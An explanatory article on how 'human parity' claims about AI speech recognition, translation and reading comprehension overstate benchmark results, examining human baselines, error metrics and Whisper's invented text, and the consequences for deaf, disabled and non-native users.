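# Overstated AI capability claims, such as "human parity", and the users who depend on the systems

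## What a human parity claim says and why it worries accessibility researchers

When an AI system scores as well as people do on a test, its makers often announce that it has reached "human parity" or "human-level" performance, or that it does a job "as well as a person". These human parity claims are one kind of capability claim, which is any public statement of what an AI system can do, whether in a paper, a press release, a demonstration, an advertisement or a product's name. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Companies and researchers have made parity claims about transcribing speech, translating news, describing photographs and diagnosing disease. Many of the people who stand to gain most from these technologies are deaf, blind or ill, or do not speak the language around them.

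Morris (2020) briefly discusses what can go wrong for those people in *AI and Accessibility*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that had circulated as a preprint since 2019. Meredith Ringel Morris is a computer scientist who then led a Microsoft Research team working on technology for disabled people. Her example is an article announcing that machine translation has reached "human parity". The result holds for very specific tasks on very specific datasets, but the public may think it also applies to translation in "the open world", where nobody has chosen the sentences in advance. Morris thinks such misunderstandings are worse for "sensitive user populations, such as people with disabilities", because a technology that really worked might fundamentally change their lives. Her complaint covers terminology, demonstrations and news articles as well as false advertising,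 and an article can mislead in this way even when the result it reports is true.

Morris names no company in that passage, but Microsoft, her employer, had made the best-known parity claims, including one about translation, and it went on making them. Microsoft's *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* is dated 14 October 2020, four months after her column appeared in print. In a longer Microsoft article on the same result, Xuedong Huang, the chief technology officer of Azure AI Cognitive Services, counted "five major human parities" in five years: speech recognition, machine translation, conversational question answering, machine reading comprehension and image captioning. Elsewhere the article names the benchmark and warns that the captioning system will not give perfect results every time, but Huang's list gives only the names of the five human abilities,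 without benchmarks or warnings.

Morris compares all this with medicine. In healthcare, she points out, bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate what a company may say about how well a treatment works, and she knew of no such rules for promises about apps and algorithms that affect people's health or daily living. The FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads* shows what the comparison would ask for. An advertisement that promotes a prescription drug's benefits must not mislead, must name at least one use that the FDA has approved, and must give the most significant risks in balance with the benefits. Transferred to translation, that would mean naming the kind of text and the pair of languages for which the evidence holds, and saying what the system tends to get wrong. (Whether the gap Morris saw still exists is a question for the law on AI advertising.)

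Her central premise is a prediction that lay readers will overgeneralise. She offers no experiment to support it, and the only work she cites at that point is an argument from examples. But breaking a parity claim into its parts makes it easy to see how readers could overgeneralise.

### The parts of a parity claim

A human parity claim has five parts. The task is what the system has to do. The benchmark supplies the items, and the scoring rule turns the system's answers into a number. The human baseline is the benchmark score of a particular group of people working under particular conditions. The fifth part is a general sentence, which usually keeps the name of the task and leaves out everything else.

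Suppose a company builds a phone app that reads medicine labels aloud. In a test on 1,000 studio photographs of labels, the app reads 96% of the words correctly. Volunteers given five seconds per photograph read 95% correctly. The company announces that its app "reads medicine labels as well as a person". Each row of the table below changes one part of this test and keeps everything else, including the app, the same. All the figures are made up.

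| Part altered | New version | App | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Studio photographs, share of words right, hurried volunteers | 96% | 95% |
| Benchmark | Photographs that blind customers took at home | 82% | 90% |
| Scoring rule | A label counts only if drug name and dose are both right | 88% | 93% |
| Human baseline | Pharmacists with no time limit | 96% | 99% |
| Task | Find and read the expiry date | 70% | 92% |

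Only the first row supports the announcement. A blind customer would want to know how often the app gets the dose right on her own photographs, which combines the second and third rows, and the company has not tested that. Changing the test could also favour the app. With dimly lit photographs, for example, it might beat the volunteers by ten points. The wording of the claim can also change while the results stay the same. It would be true to say that the app does as well as hurried volunteers on clear studio photographs, but nobody would put that in a headline.

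Huang's fourth parity, reading comprehension, follows the same pattern. In January 2018 Microsoft announced an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person". The system had an exact-match score of 82.650 on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, against 82.304 for people. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, so the system led by about a third of a percentage point.

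In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of benchmarks for natural language understanding, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) describe how Stanford's researchers got the human figure. The researchers paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to mark the shortest stretch of a paragraph that answered a question, and advised them to finish five questions in two minutes. For each question, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the correct ones. A worker who marked a slightly longer phrase than the others would therefore lose the point, though any reader would accept the answer. Declerck and colleagues think the method probably understates what people can do. In this comparison, "a person" meant a crowdworker advised to spend about 24 seconds per question, and "read a document" meant picking a phrase out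 of a paragraph.

Microsoft Research's *Bringing the power of machine reading comprehension to specialized documents* (2019) describes a test of a newer question-answering model on a car manual. The model had trained on 400,000 general question-and-answer pairs, some of them from SQuAD. It scored 0.65, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap with the reference answers, while a model trained on 94,000 questions about car manuals scored 0.83. Much of the difference came from the kinds of questions people ask. General questions often begin with "who" or "when" and ask for a name or a date, while people with a car manual ask "what should" or "how do" and need instructions. The gap was fairly easy to reduce, since 190 examples from the manual raised the general model's score above 0.76. The paper gives no human score for the manual, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done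 better than the models. But a car owner who had read the 2018 headline would have had no warning of the drop.

Weak baselines were common in that period. SuperGLUE was a leading collection of ten language tasks, and by 2023 the best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. Declerck and colleagues found that on most of the tasks, the systems answered every item while people answered only a small sample, in one case 3% of the items. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the worst-paid workers did not try very hard. Other benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that gave a human baseline and 305 that did not. Anyone who wants to claim parity on a benchmark from those 305 papers must first decide which people to compare the system with and then test them.

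The general sentence has a problem beyond loose wording. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, a model that does well on one should do well on the other, and the two should agree more closely with each other than with a test of knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked this across 56 benchmarks and 53 models and found that benchmarks with the same label agreed no better than benchmarks with different labels. A benchmark's name is therefore poor evidence that a model has the ability claimed in a headline, even when the score is sound. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that performance is only as general as the set of tasks, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. The paper also notes that this does not make the result false. Microsoft, for example, did not write SQuAD, but it did decide which of its results to announce.

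### The complaint about language

Morris cites *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which two machine learning researchers, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), wrote for a debate at one of the field's main conferences. They criticize what they call suggestive definitions, where a researcher gives a technical task or component a name with an everyday meaning, such as "curiosity", "fear" or "thought vectors", and the name implies things nobody has argued for. Later authors have to keep the name or replace it, and either choice confuses readers. One of their examples is "reading comprehension", which was once a grand challenge of AI but by 2018 referred to accurate predictions on specific datasets. This kind of renaming can make a field appear to have solved a hard problem when it has solved an easier one with the same name. The paper came out six months after Microsoft's SQuAD headline.

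Lipton and Steinhardt also object to loose "human-level" claims, such as a well-known paper's report of "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. They argue that the classifier achieved low error only on test images drawn from the same distribution as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to handle whatever cases patients bring in. They praise another paper for limiting its human-level claim to ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, rather than extending it to object recognition in general. Popular articles nevertheless continued to say that image classifiers surpassed human abilities.

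Newspapers misreported even a carefully worded paper, so careful wording by researchers is probably not enough, and more depends on the press releases and product pages that come between research and news coverage. Lipton and Steinhardt's evidence is a set of examples they picked, some from their own papers, and they say they are speculating when they suggest that the habits are becoming more common. They worry about students, journalists and policymakers, while Morris makes the same complaint but is concerned with the people who will use the system.

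### Sensitive populations

Morris does not define "sensitive user populations". A definition that fits her examples is groups for whom a wrong belief about a system's ability is unusually harmful because they depend on the system, cannot check its output, or have few alternatives. These conditions often occur together.

The least obvious concern is that some users cannot check a system's output. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, which Morris co-wrote, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) observe that a profoundly deaf person has to trust automatic captions and a blind person has to trust an object detector. A hearing viewer notices when captions are wrong, but a deaf viewer cannot tell a fluent wrong caption from a right one. Guo and colleagues suspect that the usual error scores miss this problem because they count mistakes regardless of whether the user could have caught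 them. Morris concludes that the confidence a vision system needs before it labels a picture for a sighted person's image search may be far too low for telling a blind pedestrian what is in front of her.

Whether someone belongs to a sensitive population depends on the situation as well as the person. Guo and colleagues use the social model of disability, in which an impairment becomes a disability when the surroundings fail to accommodate it, and they note that a situation can itself cause an impairment. Dependence on AI also varies with the situation. A woman who uses a translation app to read a menu on holiday risks ordering a meal she does not like. If she falls ill and the app is her only way of understanding a surgeon, she belongs to a sensitive population until an interpreter arrives. A blind man who asks his phone which tin holds the soup can check the answer by opening the tin, but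 opening two similar boxes of tablets will not tell him which is which.

### Better systems and the same habit

AI has advanced a great deal since Huang wrote his list, and a claim that was too strong in 2018 may be an understatement now. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the leading models score 85 to 88% on a set of PhD-level science questions where experts in the subject average about 70%. They also argue that "human-level" still depends on which benchmark and which people one picks. The reporting habit has continued with newer systems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that researchers often present benchmark results as if they were general abilities. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes beating people on separate tasks as the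 prevailing way to judge a system.

A useful test of any of these claims is therefore whether its description of the system fits how people use it. Overly pessimistic claims can fail this test too. A deaf student who believes a claim that automatic captions are worthless may go without captions that would have served her well.

Morris has since worked on more exact descriptions of AI performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a scheme she and colleagues proposed in 2023, which uses several levels instead of a single "human level". A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The scheme rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Morris co-wrote, sets conditions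 for the human baseline. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, should do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and access to tools.

Those rules would have caught most of the faults in the SQuAD and SuperGLUE baselines. They would not help a hospital patient judge whether the app is good enough for her, because that depends on whether her alternative is a professional interpreter, a relative with some of the language, or nobody, and not on how the app compares with a representative adult. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that benchmarks of this kind are no substitute for testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

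## Speech recognition: the 2016 parity claim and captions for deaf people

Speech recognition is first on Huang's list of five parities. Microsoft announced parity in October 2016, after a test in which software and professional transcribers wrote down the same recorded telephone calls. Deaf and hard of hearing people use this kind of software to get captions in meetings, lectures and phone calls. People whose speech is hard to follow, for instance after a stroke, can use it to dictate, control devices and make themselves understood.

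### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They line the transcript up against a correct one and count the substitutions (S), where the software wrote a wrong word, the deletions (D), where it left a word out, and the insertions (I), where it added a word. They then divide the total by N, the number of words the speaker actually said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

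*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) gives an example in which the speaker says "please open the windows" and the software writes "open a window". The software drops one word and replaces two, so the error rate is 3/4, or 75%, though most people who read the transcript would still open a window. The rate can exceed 100% because software can add more words than the speaker said.

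Word error rate counts every error equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. Suppose a doctor speaks 500 words to a deaf patient who is reading captions, including "Do not take ibuprofen with these tablets." If the captions omit only the word "not", the error rate is 1/500, or 0.2%, which is an excellent score, but the patient reads the opposite of the instruction. If other software wrote "a" for "the" fifteen times in the same talk, its error rate would be 3%, but the patient would still understand the instruction.

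Real systems also produce pairs of transcripts in which the one with fewer word errors loses more of the meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a speaker who asked "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", for an error rate of 20%, and another wrote "how to spell exercise", for 40%. A score for meaning, fitted to the judgments of six human readers, gave the first transcript 42 out of 100 and the second 90. However, the two scores ranked 29 systems in nearly the same order. Word error rate is therefore a reasonable way to choose between systems, but a patient can't conclude from a low rate that the sentence in front of her is safe to act on.

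### The Microsoft and IBM measurements

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used a test set that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had put together in 2000. In one part, Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone. In the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for professional transcribers, and 11.0% on CallHome, against 11.3%. (These are the figures from a revision of February 2017. At the time of the announcement the system's Switchboard figure was 5.9%, the same as the transcribers'.)

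Microsoft measured human error rates through a transcription process it already used. Every week it sent dozens of hours of recordings to a commercial transcription company, where one person wrote a transcript and a second listened again and corrected it. One week the researchers included the test recordings without comment. The transcribers, like the software, were given short fragments from one side of a call. Xiong and colleagues wanted the error rate of professionals "going about their normal everyday business", which was a sensible thing to measure and better than relying on the 4% figure that researchers had quoted for years, which came from a "personal communication" in an older paper.

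The software beat the transcribers by only 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard, or about 21 of some 21,400 words, and by about 65 words on CallHome. One type of error could outweigh the Switchboard lead. The software wrote an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh" in 29 places where the speaker had only hesitated ("uh"), while the transcribers made this mistake four times. Stolcke and Droppo, both members of the Microsoft team, ran several statistical tests and found no significant difference between the software and the transcribers (*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, 2017). "Parity" was therefore a fair word for the result, as long as it meant parity with ordinary commercial transcription of these recordings.

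IBM, which had a competing system, thought 5.9% seemed a high error rate for people. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had the transcription company Appen select three transcribers with good records and a senior colleague to check their work. The three worked independently, and the first pass alone took them 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's newest system beat Microsoft's on both, but Saon and colleagues concluded that it had not reached human performance on either.

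| Who transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial transcribers, usual routine | 5.9% | 11.3% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Best of three selected transcribers, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% | Saon and colleagues |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% | Saon and colleagues |

Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They also thought that the Switchboard test made the software look more accurate than it was, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations.

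Stolcke and Droppo checked this by examining the four speakers who were not in the software's training data. Its error rate was higher for them, at 7.5% against 5.9% for the others. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, did worse on the same four by almost the same amount (7.7% against 6.0%), so the four were probably just harder to follow. The sample is very small, but on this point the evidence favours Microsoft.

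Stolcke and Droppo were less successful in challenging IBM's human figures. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and could apparently hear whole conversations, and IBM reported the result of whichever of the three did best on the test itself. Stolcke and Droppo asked where such efforts should stop, since one could always hire more people or let them confer. That's a good question, but choosing the best transcriber explains little of the gap between the two companies' human figures. Even the weakest of IBM's three had error rates of 5.6% and 7.8% after checking, and the second figure, for CallHome, is far below the 11.3% that Microsoft had measured there.

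How accurately people transcribe speech depends heavily on how careful they are. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study of similar calls in which very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%. A company that wants to claim parity can therefore choose between honest human baselines whose error rates differ by about a factor of two.

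Stolcke and Droppo also ran a guessing game at a conference. Players saw a correct transcript alongside a human attempt and a machine attempt, and had to guess which attempt was the machine's. They were right in 188 of 353 rounds, or 53%, which is about what chance would give. Human and machine mistakes evidently look alike on paper, at least to people who can't hear the recording (the sound playback didn't work). The game didn't test whether the mistakes are equally harmful to a reader who depends on the transcript.

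Later in 2017 Microsoft accepted that careful transcribers could reach a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard and announced that its system had reached the same rate. The company listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

None of this tested live captioning. The transcribers worked from recordings, and IBM's listened to them several times, while a captioner in a lecture hears each sentence once and has to keep up. Microsoft's software was also too slow for live use. Each of its main component networks took 1.2 to 1.4 times the length of a recording to process it on a fast graphics card, and the full system combined several of them. The comparison that would have mattered to a deaf student was between live software and live captioners, and either might have done better.

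### How the claim spread

Microsoft's main announcement in 2016 was fairly careful. It described software that could recognize the words in a conversation "as well as a person does", named the Switchboard test and had a section headed "Parity, not perfection". It also said the researchers still had to make the system work in noisy places and for all voices, "regardless of age, accent or ability". But it listed accessibility tools among the products that would benefit, so a deaf reader could reasonably have thought the milestone applied to her captions.

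A shorter notice by Chansanchai, of Microsoft's news staff, repeated most of the longer announcement's opening but enlarged the claim by changing one phrase to say that the technology now "understands a conversation as well as a person does". In the longer announcement, Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the speech research group, had called the move from recognition to understanding "the next frontier".

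Journalists took the claim further. Engadget's *Microsoft's speech recognition engine listens as well as a human* (2016) said that people miss 5.9% of a conversation when they transcribe it "all in one go", although two people had worked on each transcript. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) opened with "Robots are now just as good at transcribing speech as humans." SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016) suggested the news could be "the death knell for stenographers everywhere". Many live captioners are stenographers, so this was in effect a prediction about a service that deaf people use.

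Some coverage was better. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity--Sort Of* pointed out that two transcripts with the same error rate may not be equally easy to understand, and gave the confusion between "uh" and "uh-huh" as an example.

Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, reports that his company's automatic transcripts of video calls ranged from very good to unusable, depending on who was talking. This surprised colleagues who had heard the parity claims, but not those who had worked on speech recognition. Beaver calls the claims "an uncashed check" for many users. He also notes, in Microsoft's defence, that its speech group openly said in talks that parity on one benchmark was not parity everywhere. His colleagues' surprise is only an anecdote, but it suggests the kind of misreading that Morris predicted.

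### Speakers who differ from the test speakers

Beaver cites a 2021 study in which commercial services had average error rates of 32 to 59% on non-native speakers. Four years later, McGuire tested five services on learners of English with six first languages, including Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. He used a variant of word error rate that cannot exceed 100%. The best services had error rates of 5.4% and 5.6% on sentences the learners read aloud, and the lowest rate was 6.3% when the learners told a story in their own words. The progress since 2021 is hard to doubt, although some of the difference may be due to better sound, since McGuire used laboratory recordings.

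McGuire describes the results for read speech as approaching human-level accuracy. He compares them with a human error rate of about 5.8%, which came from earlier studies, including Microsoft's, that used other recordings. He notes that human listeners might do worse on learners' speech, in which case the software may already match or outperform them.

A low average error rate can still hide a high rate for one group. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared speech recognisers on six accents of English. Whisper large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had the lowest overall error rate, but its rate on Indian-accented speech was 19.0%, slightly worse than that of a much smaller Whisper model. Half of those errors were insertions, mostly the same words repeated in a loop. Another model, Qwen3, had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% on all six accents, so it would have served someone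 with an Indian accent better despite ranking lower overall.

Error rates vary even more among deaf people who speak. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that recognition software consistently does worse on the voices of deaf and hard of hearing people, because companies mostly train it on fluent speakers without disabilities. For *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), DeVries, Okosi and colleagues asked 20 deaf and hard of hearing people to give spoken commands to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa made no errors with half of them. Two had an error rate of 100% and often couldn't get the device to wake up. The other eight had error rates between 0.6% and 31%.

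No single figure describes that group. Alexa failed to understand one participant, who had worked for years with hearing colleagues who could. For that person, human listeners were far better than the machine. Another participant had instead missed out by having too little faith in the technology. This person had never tried a voice assistant and was amazed that it worked: "I could have been doing this all along and I just had no idea."

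Conditions such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS can cause dysarthria, in which a person has poor control of the muscles used for speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that earlier studies often found speech recognition error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe cases. Zheng and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for speakers with dysarthria and by a factor of five for those without. The relative gap between the two groups therefore widened over the period that included the parity claims.

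One cause was a shortage of recordings. For most of that time the largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, set out to fix this. For its 2025 challenge it gave researchers recordings from a pool of 524 people and tested their systems on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The winning system had an error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified Whisper model. About three quarters of the recorded speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the result is weaker evidence about the other conditions.

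A second challenge, in 2026, included many more speakers with ALS, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports an error rate of 11.69%, against 21.53% for the organisers' baseline. A version of the system for live use runs on ordinary processors with a delay of about a second, whereas Microsoft's 2016 system was a slow combination of networks.

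Nguyen and colleagues also split their results by how badly standard software handled each speaker, this time counting wrong characters instead of wrong words. For new speakers saying new sentences, the error rate was 1.9% in the easiest group and 30.6% in the hardest. Training on impaired speech had helped the hardest group most, lowering its rate from 51.9%. The system got 2.6% of characters wrong on sentences used in training and 6.4% on new ones, so a test that reuses training sentences will make a product look better than it is.

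Accuracy also depends on what people say. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), a system had a word error rate of 7.9% when people with severe impairments gave commands to a digital assistant, and 30.5% when they spoke freely. A phone might correctly set a timer for one of these speakers but get many words wrong when she dictates a message to her doctor.

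### Invented text

Older recognisers mostly got individual words wrong. Some newer ones also add whole sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. The best-known case is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. According to an Associated Press investigation by Schellmann (2024) and a colleague, OpenAI had advertised Whisper as having near "human level robustness and accuracy".

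In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and ran them through the system twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change from run to run, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand. Schellmann co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the investigation.

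Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one segment, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about egg wash. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they contained, for example, violence, made-up names and relationships, false health details or links to websites. In a segment about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

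At 1.4%, an hour of such speech would contain about five inventions. The true figure may have been higher, because the method misses any invention that comes out the same both times. Yet inventions barely raise the word error rate. The speakers averaged about 14 words per segment, so if each invention were ten words long, all 187 together would add only about one percentage point. A hospital comparing products by that rate might never notice the problem. A deaf reader would also have had little reason to suspect the inventions, because they were fluent and often followed an accurate transcript of what the speaker had said.

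Invented text was more common when speakers paused for longer. Long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia, so the people most exposed to these errors have particular trouble speaking up to correct them. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, point out in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that many also find it hard to write or type, so they depend on speech software more than most. They compared six commercial services and found error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Their transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one of the companies has since replaced its model.

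Researchers have made progress in stopping Whisper from inventing text. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of the model, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had singled out, though it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the activity inside Whisper large-v3 while it was running. This reduced the share of recordings without speech for which it produced text from 87% to 27%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech.

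Recordings without speech are a much harsher test than an interview with pauses, so these percentages do not mean that a quarter of ordinary captions are invented. But the problem persists. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as still the model that people actually run, and says its transcripts are used to train other models. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, three strong recent recognisers from other developers also produced text for 25 to 29% of files that contained only noise. The study's own system, which learns when to write nothing, did so for 4.5%.

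### Replacing captioners and relay operators

Deaf people have long relied on captioners, who type what speakers say in meetings and on live television, and on relay operators, who type what the other party says in a telephone call. Both services cost money, and software that transcribes "as well as a person" would seem to make them unnecessary.

The World Federation of the Deaf and the International Federation of Hard of Hearing People objected in a joint statement, after Japan had reported a proposal to use speech recognition for relay calls in September 2018. They pointed to poor sound on telephone lines, background noise, and names and technical terms that the software doesn't know. Mistakes of this kind matter most in emergency calls. They also asked governments that had no public relay service yet not to use the promise of automatic captions as an excuse for delay. (For people whose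 first language is a sign language, they added, captions of any kind are no substitute for video relay.)

The federations welcomed research on speech recognition and accepted that it might one day replace operators, but only with verifiable evidence of accuracy and service quality, and significant support from the people who use the service. A claim of parity on Switchboard meets neither condition.

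The United States had already taken a different course. In June 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the fund that pays for relay calls, ruled that the fund could also pay for captioned calls in which software alone writes the captions. These calls serve people who can speak for themselves but cannot hear the reply well enough. Until then a human assistant had taken part, often by repeating the other party's words clearly into speech recognition software. To do without the assistant, a provider needs the FCC's approval and must show that it meets the minimum standards for relay service. The FCC saw advantages in cost, speed and privacy, since few people want a stranger listening to a call with their doctor. In the same document it opened an inquiry into how to measure the quality of captions, whereas the federations wanted measures agreed before automatic service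 began.

Employers can make the same substitution without asking a regulator. Pulitzer Center's *AI-Powered Productivity Tools That Can Make Life Harder* (2024), a story first written for the *Financial Times*, describes Paul Meyer, a deaf recruiter who had worked with human interpreters and captioners for almost four decades. During the pandemic, companies began to rely on automatic captions. According to Meyer, his company "thought the AI technology for captioning was perfect" and could not understand why he was missing so much. He later lost his job, and he believes the lack of proper support made him an easy target. This is one man's account, and it doesn't reveal where his employer got the idea that the captions were perfect. But it shows how an overstated claim can hurt a deaf employee who never believed it, because his employer chooses the captions he relies on.

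The argument looks very different where there was no captioner to replace. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that trained captioners are expensive and scarce. People don't book them for casual conversations. Dimitri Kanevsky, a Google researcher who lost his hearing as a small child and whose speech is hard for strangers to follow, told the *Financial Times* about an app that learns its user's voice and shows their words as text. At a mathematics conference, it let him have spontaneous conversations with other participants for the first time since he began working in the 1980s, a benefit that would justify keeping the app even with an error rate of 10%.

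Kuhn and colleagues tested having people without professional training correct automatic captions as they appear. They tried this with 75 participants and discussed captions with 25 deaf and hard of hearing people in focus groups. The corrections could make captions accurate enough for deaf and hard of hearing users to rate them as understandable. Focus group participants also valued that somebody was making the effort.

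## Machine translation: the 2018 parity claim and people who need an interpreter

On 14 March 2018, a year and a half after its claim about speech, Microsoft said its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters had scored the system's sentences about as highly as those of professional translators. Mistranslations can be even harder to catch than wrong captions, because there may be nobody present who reads both languages. A hospital patient who reads only Chinese can't compare her translated instructions with the English original, and neither can a nurse who reads only English.

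### What Microsoft measured

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, used 2,001 sentences from a test set released in 2017 by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main annual competition. Crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention.

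| Who or what translated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators hired for the study | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The choice of human baseline greatly affected the result. Microsoft could have claimed a clear win over WMT's own human translation, but its researchers thought that translation was poor and, to their credit, paid for a better one.

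The table also shows that the research system, which combined the output of nine models, scored 13 points higher than the translator Microsoft was offering the public a few months earlier. Someone who read about human parity and then opened the app on their phone had no reason to expect that gap.

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. They pointed out that translations at parity could still contain errors, and that parity on one test set "does not automatically generalize to other domains or language pairs".

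Microsoft made two announcements, and the longer one included most of these limits. It described a system that could translate "sentences of news articles" as well as a person, and Microsoft's researchers cautioned that translation was not a solved problem (Microsoft, 2018). Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, said they had chosen a "best-case situation", with plenty of training data and the ordinary vocabulary of general news. *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), a short post on the company's translation blog, opened with a system that translates "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English". It did not mention news until the next paragraph, where it described the test set.

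### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Researchers use a significance test to check whether a difference is bigger than chance would easily produce. If the difference isn't significant, the two translations may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Under Microsoft's definition, a researcher could therefore claim parity by collecting very little data.

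The sign test is one of the simplest significance tests. Raters pick the better of a human and a machine translation of the same text. If the two are equally good, each pick is like a fair coin toss. The test counts the picks for the human version and calculates how often a fair coin would give a count at least as lopsided. By convention, the result is significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

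Suppose that raters really do prefer the human version, by 55 to 45. With 189 picks, the human version needs at least 109 wins for a significant result, but on average it will get only 104. (A count of 80 or fewer would be significant in the machine's favour.) If X is the number of human wins, the chance of finding nothing is

P(81 ≤ X ≤ 108) ≈ 0.75

so three studies out of four would miss a real preference and could report parity. With 1,000 picks the human version needs 532 wins and gets 550 on average, and only about one study in eight would miss the preference.

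To show that two translations are equally good, a researcher has to decide in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, perhaps a 55 to 45 split in raters' picks in either direction, and then collect enough picks to rule out anything larger. If raters truly have no preference, about 860 picks give an 80% chance of ruling out a bigger difference.

Microsoft's study had at least 1,827 scores for each set of translations, enough to detect the 1.2-point gap between the professional translators and the people who corrected Google's output. A lack of data is therefore a poor explanation for the tie at the top of the table. The more serious objections concern which texts the raters saw, how much of each text they saw, and who the raters were.

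### Whole articles and professional raters

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, so other researchers could test the claim within months. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed the human and machine versions side by side to professional translators, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average. Four of them saw the Chinese original and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. They judged some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

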